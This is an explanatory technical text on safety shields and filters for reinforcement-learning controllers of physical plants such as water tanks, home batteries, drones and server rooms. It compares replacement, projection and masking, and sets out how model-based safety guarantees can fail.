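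The software solves the game by working backwards from the states that break a rule. The tank counts as dry below 1 litre. If 1 litre is left and the valve must stay closed for another second, the opponent can drain the tank, so the software marks that state as lost. With 2 litres left and two seconds to wait, the opponent can force the state just marked, so that state is also lost. For the same reason, closing the valve at 3 litres loses. Closing it at 4 litres is safe, because at least 1 litre remains when the valve may open again, and from then on the inflow at least matches the outflow. The software repeats this process until it finds no more lost states. The remaining states are recoverable, meaning the system can keep every rule forever whatever the opponent does.

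The same reasoning applies near the top. A newly opened valve can add 6 litres before it may close, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. A layer that checks only one step ahead would allow opening at 95 litres, because the next level can't exceed 97. It would then be unable to close the valve in time.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some plant consistent with the abstraction, that action would risk a violation whatever the controller did afterwards. The shield may therefore block actions that are safe in the real plant. For example, if the outflow never exceeded half a litre a second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it.

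### Safety from the first action

Alshiekh and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "regardless of how fast the learning process converges". The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses actions. If the tank starts in a recoverable state, the shield permits at least one action, and every action it permits leads to another recoverable state. The same argument applies at the next step. An untrained controller that picks valve settings at random is therefore as safe as one that has trained for years, provided the real tank fits the abstraction.

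The shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions or replace unsafe actions after the controller proposes them. In the second arrangement, the controller can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid where a simulated robot had to avoid another moving robot, the controller found the best route only when it ranked three actions instead of proposing one and received no penalty for corrections. Otherwise, it settled on a worse route. In the tank test, the controllers reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

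A trained controller still needs its shield. If an unsafe proposal receives the reward of the action that replaces it, training does not discourage such proposals. Penalties discourage them but don't guarantee that they disappear.

Shielding also preserves any convergence guarantee the learning algorithm had, as in the theorem of Oh and colleagues for a perfect layer. This requires that the controller observe the shield's state as well as the plant's, and that the shield choose replacement actions by a fixed rule.

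### An hour of battery power in reserve

A game with a few hundred states suits a valve that is either open or closed, but battery power varies continuously, so a filter for it has to work with sets of states. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) describes such a filter for a simulated house with a solar panel, two batteries and a grid connection. Each minute, an RL controller sets the battery power and how much electricity to buy or sell, aiming to keep costs low. The filter has to ensure that the batteries could always run the house for an hour if the grid connection failed.

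It uses a known model of each battery:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \tau\,\eta\,p_t - \tau\,\mu\,e_t$$

where $e$ is the stored energy, $p$ the power taken from the battery, $\tau$ the time step, $\eta$ a factor for charging or discharging losses and $\mu$ the rate of self-discharge. The calculation starts at the end of an imagined outage, when any charge within the batteries' limits is acceptable. It finds every charge from which some permitted battery power leads into that set a minute later, removes those outside the limits, and repeats this 60 times. The result is the set of charges that would last the hour. During operation, a projection makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the batteries in this set.

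Suppose the house will use 1.96 kW for the next hour, with no sun. Discharging loses 2 per cent, so an hour-long outage would take 2.00 kWh from the batteries. Another 0.68 kWh must always stay in them, so the reserve is 2.68 kWh, ignoring self-discharge. The batteries now hold 2.70 kWh, and the controller proposes discharging them at 5 kW for a minute to sell the surplus. That would leave about 2.61 kWh. The filter cuts the discharge to about 1.18 kW, which leaves 2.68 kWh, and buys the other 0.78 kW the house needs from the grid.

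The table shows the largest shortfall in the reserve over 50 simulated days. In all three configurations, the filter enforced the batteries' ordinary limits and the balance of supply and demand.

| Reserve enforced in training | Reserve enforced in operation | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.000000061 kWh |
| Yes | No | 0.40 kWh |
| No, only penalised | No | 0.67 kWh |

The shortfall with the full filter is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kWh, or 0.2 joules, which has no practical effect. Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute it to the solver's tolerance of 10⁻⁸, though it exceeds that tolerance. In the example house, a shortfall of 0.40 kWh would end the supply 12 minutes early, and one of 0.67 kWh 20 minutes early. The controller that had only a penalty kept running short even after its reward had converged.

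Because of the reserve, the mean daily cost was about 7 per cent higher with the full filter than with the penalty alone. The filter took at most 0.23 seconds per decision, well within the one-minute cycle.

This filter has a hard guarantee, which the learned voltage constraints of Mylonas and colleagues lack, but the guarantee holds only if the battery equations are right and the solar and demand forecasts stay within their stated error. Eichelbeck and colleagues had no real forecasts, so they made some by smoothing the measured data and adding noise. The model also omits power-line losses. The experiment therefore confirms that the filter enforces its own constraint, but not that a real house would have power for the hour.

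### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three ways of intervening on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They trained controllers with five RL algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. Every layer used the same precomputed set of recoverable states, so differences in reward came mainly from the type of intervention. None of the protected controllers broke a limit, while the unprotected ones broke limits during training, even after they had converged.

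On the drone task, action replacement, which substituted a random action from the verified safe set, earned the most reward on average and intervened least. Projection intervened more often, possibly because it puts each corrected action on the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step, and a run of unsafe proposals can soon leave almost none. Their version of masking stretched or shrank the controller's output to fit a box of safe actions. The box had to be centred in the full range of actions, so the method excluded safe actions outside it. Masking worked well on the pendulum and had mixed results on the drone.

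How corrections were used in training the controller also affected reward. In the server-room example for the 2018 layer, the controller proposed (3, 1) and the layer executed (2.2, 0.6) instead. The training software can credit the resulting reward to either the proposed or the executed action, and it can also deduct a penalty for the correction.

| Intervention | Crediting the proposal | Adding a penalty for corrections | Crediting the executed action |
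|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Good reward | Highest reward, fewest interventions | Lower reward |
| Projection | Much lower reward than replacement | Highest reward, fewest interventions | Higher reward than crediting the proposal |

Replacement and projection with the penalty earned more reward on average than the unprotected controllers. Crediting the executed action probably hurt replacement because a random substitute can be very different from any action the controller would have chosen. This was a particular problem for PPO, which assumes its training data come from its own current behaviour. Cinun and Hu's results with a walking robot weaken the case for penalties in unfamiliar conditions.

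The protected controllers started with higher rewards than the unprotected ones and converged about as fast or faster. One likely reason is that they had fewer actions to explore. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless engineers already have a barrier function or a similar optimisation, partly because small numerical errors can prevent the solver from finding a solution. Two low-dimensional balancing tasks are a narrow basis for that advice. Field evidence is also scarce, since only a handful of the 47 provably safe methods in their survey had run on physical machines.

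### How model-based guarantees fail

Suppose a leak raises the tank's maximum outflow from 1 to 1.5 litres a second. The shield lets the controller close the valve at 4 litres. The level falls to 2.5 and then to 1 litre, and the tank runs dry before the valve may open again.

When the shield designed by Alshiekh and colleagues detects behaviour outside the abstraction, it permits every action. Their proof covers only plants that fit the abstraction, so the game counts any other behaviour as a win for the system. Permitting every action makes sense in the proof but is a poor response in a real plant, where the mismatch should trigger an alarm and a backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues describe methods that run a separate monitor to check whether recent behaviour still fits the model.

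An abstraction can also omit a fault. The tank's abstraction assumes closing the valve stops the inflow. If the valve sticks open at 98 litres, the tank can overflow within two seconds, whatever the shield commands. Engineers can test an abstraction against recordings of the real plant, which is called conformance checking. But recordings contain only what has already happened, so a formal model can miss rare events for the same reason a learned one does.

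The proof for the drone benchmark also holds only if disturbances, such as gusts, stay within a fixed range. Assuming a wider range is safer but leaves the controller fewer actions. Engineers can estimate a tighter range from data, but the guarantee then depends on the conditions those data covered.

A shield with a correct model can still fail if its sensors are wrong. If the level sensor reads 3 litres too low, it shows 93 litres when the tank holds 96. The shield then permits opening the valve, and three seconds later the total could reach 102 litres, more than the tank can hold. Experiments can hide this problem. In a test on *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the controller saw only the screen, while the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator. A real machine has to measure such quantities, with some error.

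A car that provably meets its safety specification can still be in an accident. No driving policy can prevent every collision, because another car can always drive into a stationary one. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable violations caused by others.

The filter may also fail to compute a correction. In theory, every recoverable state has a safe action, but rounding errors in Krasowski and colleagues' projection sometimes caused the solver to find none. One remedy is to plan several steps ahead and store the sequence of safe actions, so that the filter can continue with the stored plan if the next calculation fails. This works as long as the model that produced the plan is accurate.

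Computation limits all these methods as plants grow. If five tanks with about 600 states each had to share one water supply, their joint game would have about 8 × 10¹³ states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates recoverable sets of almost any shape for continuous systems, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. The battery filter represents its sets as constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes with added linear equations, here for the balance of supply and demand. The computation they require grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but they cannot represent sets of every shape.

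A good abstraction can avoid much of this growth. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built for a simulated car used only information about which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and it took two seconds to compute. The size of the car's neural-network controller did not affect the shield.

### Learning the plant but not the backup

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, combine a learned model with a predesigned backup controller. The model, a Gaussian process, predicts the next state with an uncertainty estimate that grows where data are sparse. Engineers must supply the safety limits, the backup controller, the disturbance bounds and an invariant set (a region in which the backup can keep the plant indefinitely).

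For each proposed action, the shield forecasts what would happen if the plant took that action and the backup then took over for up to $N$ steps. With a single quantity and an upper limit $C$, the check is

$$\mu_t + z\sigma_t \le C \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, N$$

where $\mu_t$ is the forecast, $\sigma_t$ its standard deviation and $z$ is 3.82 by default. The forecast must also end inside the invariant set, with the same allowance for uncertainty. If either check fails, the backup acts immediately.

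Suppose a server room has a limit of 27°C and the highest forecast is 26.1°C. If the standard deviation is 0.2°C, the upper estimate is 26.86°C and the action passes this check. If it is 0.3°C, the upper estimate is 27.25°C and the action fails. Luo and colleagues' cooling filter used a similar formula, but with a multiplier of 1 and a single forecast of the next 15 minutes.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove a probabilistic guarantee by adding up the risk of each step. If the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per step, an episode of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 98 per cent, and one of 1,000 steps with probability at least 90 per cent. The proof assumes that the learned model is well calibrated, meaning that its errors are about as large as its predicted uncertainty implies. It also treats every forecast as normally distributed.

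In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, statistical tests rejected the assumption that errors were normally distributed for most forecasts more than ten steps ahead, although Goodall and Belardinelli consider the departures small. The samples came from the learned model, so the tests could not show how the real errors were distributed. The multiplier of 3.82 gives 99.99 per cent coverage for a single variable, but with four variables an uncertainty region of that size contains only about 99.4 per cent of a normal distribution. The true risk may still be small, since only errors towards a limit matter, but the stated bound doesn't follow from this multiplier.

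The observed results were better than the bound. In each of ten simulated tasks, the shielded controller averaged zero recorded violations over five runs at the end of training. Temporary violations occurred earlier in training, because the model was not yet calibrated. The software also began with data from random actions, 1,000 steps by default. A plant that acts every five minutes would take about three and a half days to collect that much data, and something else would have to protect it during that time.

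Caution reduced performance in some tasks. In one where a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, the shielded controller earned 30.7 points. A method that only kept the average penalty for violations within a limit earned 152 and was safe in 98 per cent of cases.

The shield is also slow. With 1,000 data points and four state variables, checking five steps ahead took 0.75 seconds and checking 100 took 6.5 seconds. That is fast enough for a cooling plant but too slow for a real balancing pole. Checking by random simulation would be slower still. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the risk of a violation is below 1 in 10,000, it would require about 46,000 simulated futures for each proposed action, all without a violation. Simulating only 5,000 futures of 100 steps took 116 seconds.

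One test used a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. The robot stayed upright and received the full 1,000 points for doing so, but the shield overrode the learned controller at every step because the invariant set was so small that almost every state counted as unrecoverable. The set was also less certain than the theory requires, because Goodall and Belardinelli estimated it by simulation, with 256 runs for each candidate size. By the $3/N$ rule, 256 runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 1.2 per cent.

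### Keeping every model that fits the data

When the plant is unknown, data-driven reachability permits an action only if the action is safe under every model that could have produced the recorded data. The method needs a bound on the disturbances and an assumption about the form of the model.

Suppose each step of closing a valve warms a room by an unknown amount $g$, and disturbances add or remove at most 0.1 degrees. In one record, closing the valve by one step warmed the room by 0.45 degrees, so $g$ is between 0.35 and 0.55. In another, two steps warmed it by 0.84 degrees, which narrows the range to 0.37–0.47. If the room is now at 25.4°C and the controller proposes three steps, the warmest possible result is 25.4 + 3 × 0.47 + 0.1 = 26.91°C. This is below the 27°C limit, so the filter permits the action.

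If disturbances can reach 0.2 degrees, the same records allow $g$ to be as high as 0.52, and the room could reach 27.16°C. The hard guarantee therefore depends on the disturbance bound, and records that look consistent with the tighter bound don't prove that bound is correct.

This approach is more cautious than an ordinary fit when the logs are poor. If operators always moved the fans and the valve together, many models would fit the logs. The 2018 layer would use one of them, while a filter that keeps them all would reject actions that moved the fans and valve separately, unless engineers could supply other limits on the effects of each. The plant would be safe, but the controller could do little that the operators hadn't already done.

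Krasowski and colleagues describe two methods of this family that Selim and colleagues published in 2022. One replaces an unsafe action with another that pushes the set of possible future states away from danger, and the other finds the nearest safe action. The tests covered a simulated drone and a mobile robot. Krasowski and colleagues say this kind of set calculation can handle uncertainty in the starting state, the plant's dynamics and outside disturbances, as long as all the uncertainty is bounded.

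### Learned, mixed and formal layers side by side

The run-time figures in the table come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Layer | Prior knowledge | Data | Protection begins | Time per decision | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned: the 2018 layer | Safety signals and their limits | 1,000 episodes of random actions in the original tests | After its model has trained | 0.8 milliseconds | Forecast error larger than the margin, or no safe action at the next step |
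| Learned: a safety critic, as in the Unrolling Safety Layer | A cost for each violation | Continuing experience that includes violations | Gradually, as the critic learns | 2.5 milliseconds | No proof to void; fails where the critic underestimates danger |
| Learned: a barrier function from demonstrations | Equations of motion | Safe samples dense enough to cover the region | After training and a check of the theorem's conditions | One projection | Gaps in the data, an underestimated Lipschitz constant or wrong equations |
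| Mixed: Gaussian-process shield of Goodall and Belardinelli | Limits, backup controller, invariant set and disturbance bounds | 1,000 steps by default | Once the model is well calibrated | 0.75 to 6.5 seconds | Poor calibration, forecasts that aren't normally distributed or a wrong invariant set |
| Mixed: data-driven reachability | Limits, form of the model and disturbance bounds | Recorded steps with varied actions | Once the records narrow the possible models enough | Grows polynomially with the number of state variables for most types of set | A disturbance bound that is too low or a model of the wrong form |
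| Formal: battery filter of Eichelbeck and colleagues | Battery equations, limits and forecast error bounds | None to train the filter, but current readings and forecasts | First action | 0.02 seconds on average, 0.23 at most | Wrong equations, forecast errors beyond the bound or faulty readings |
| Formal: shield of Alshiekh and colleagues | Written rules and a finite abstraction | None | First action | A look-up in a precomputed table | Behaviour missing from the abstraction, a missing rule or faulty readings |
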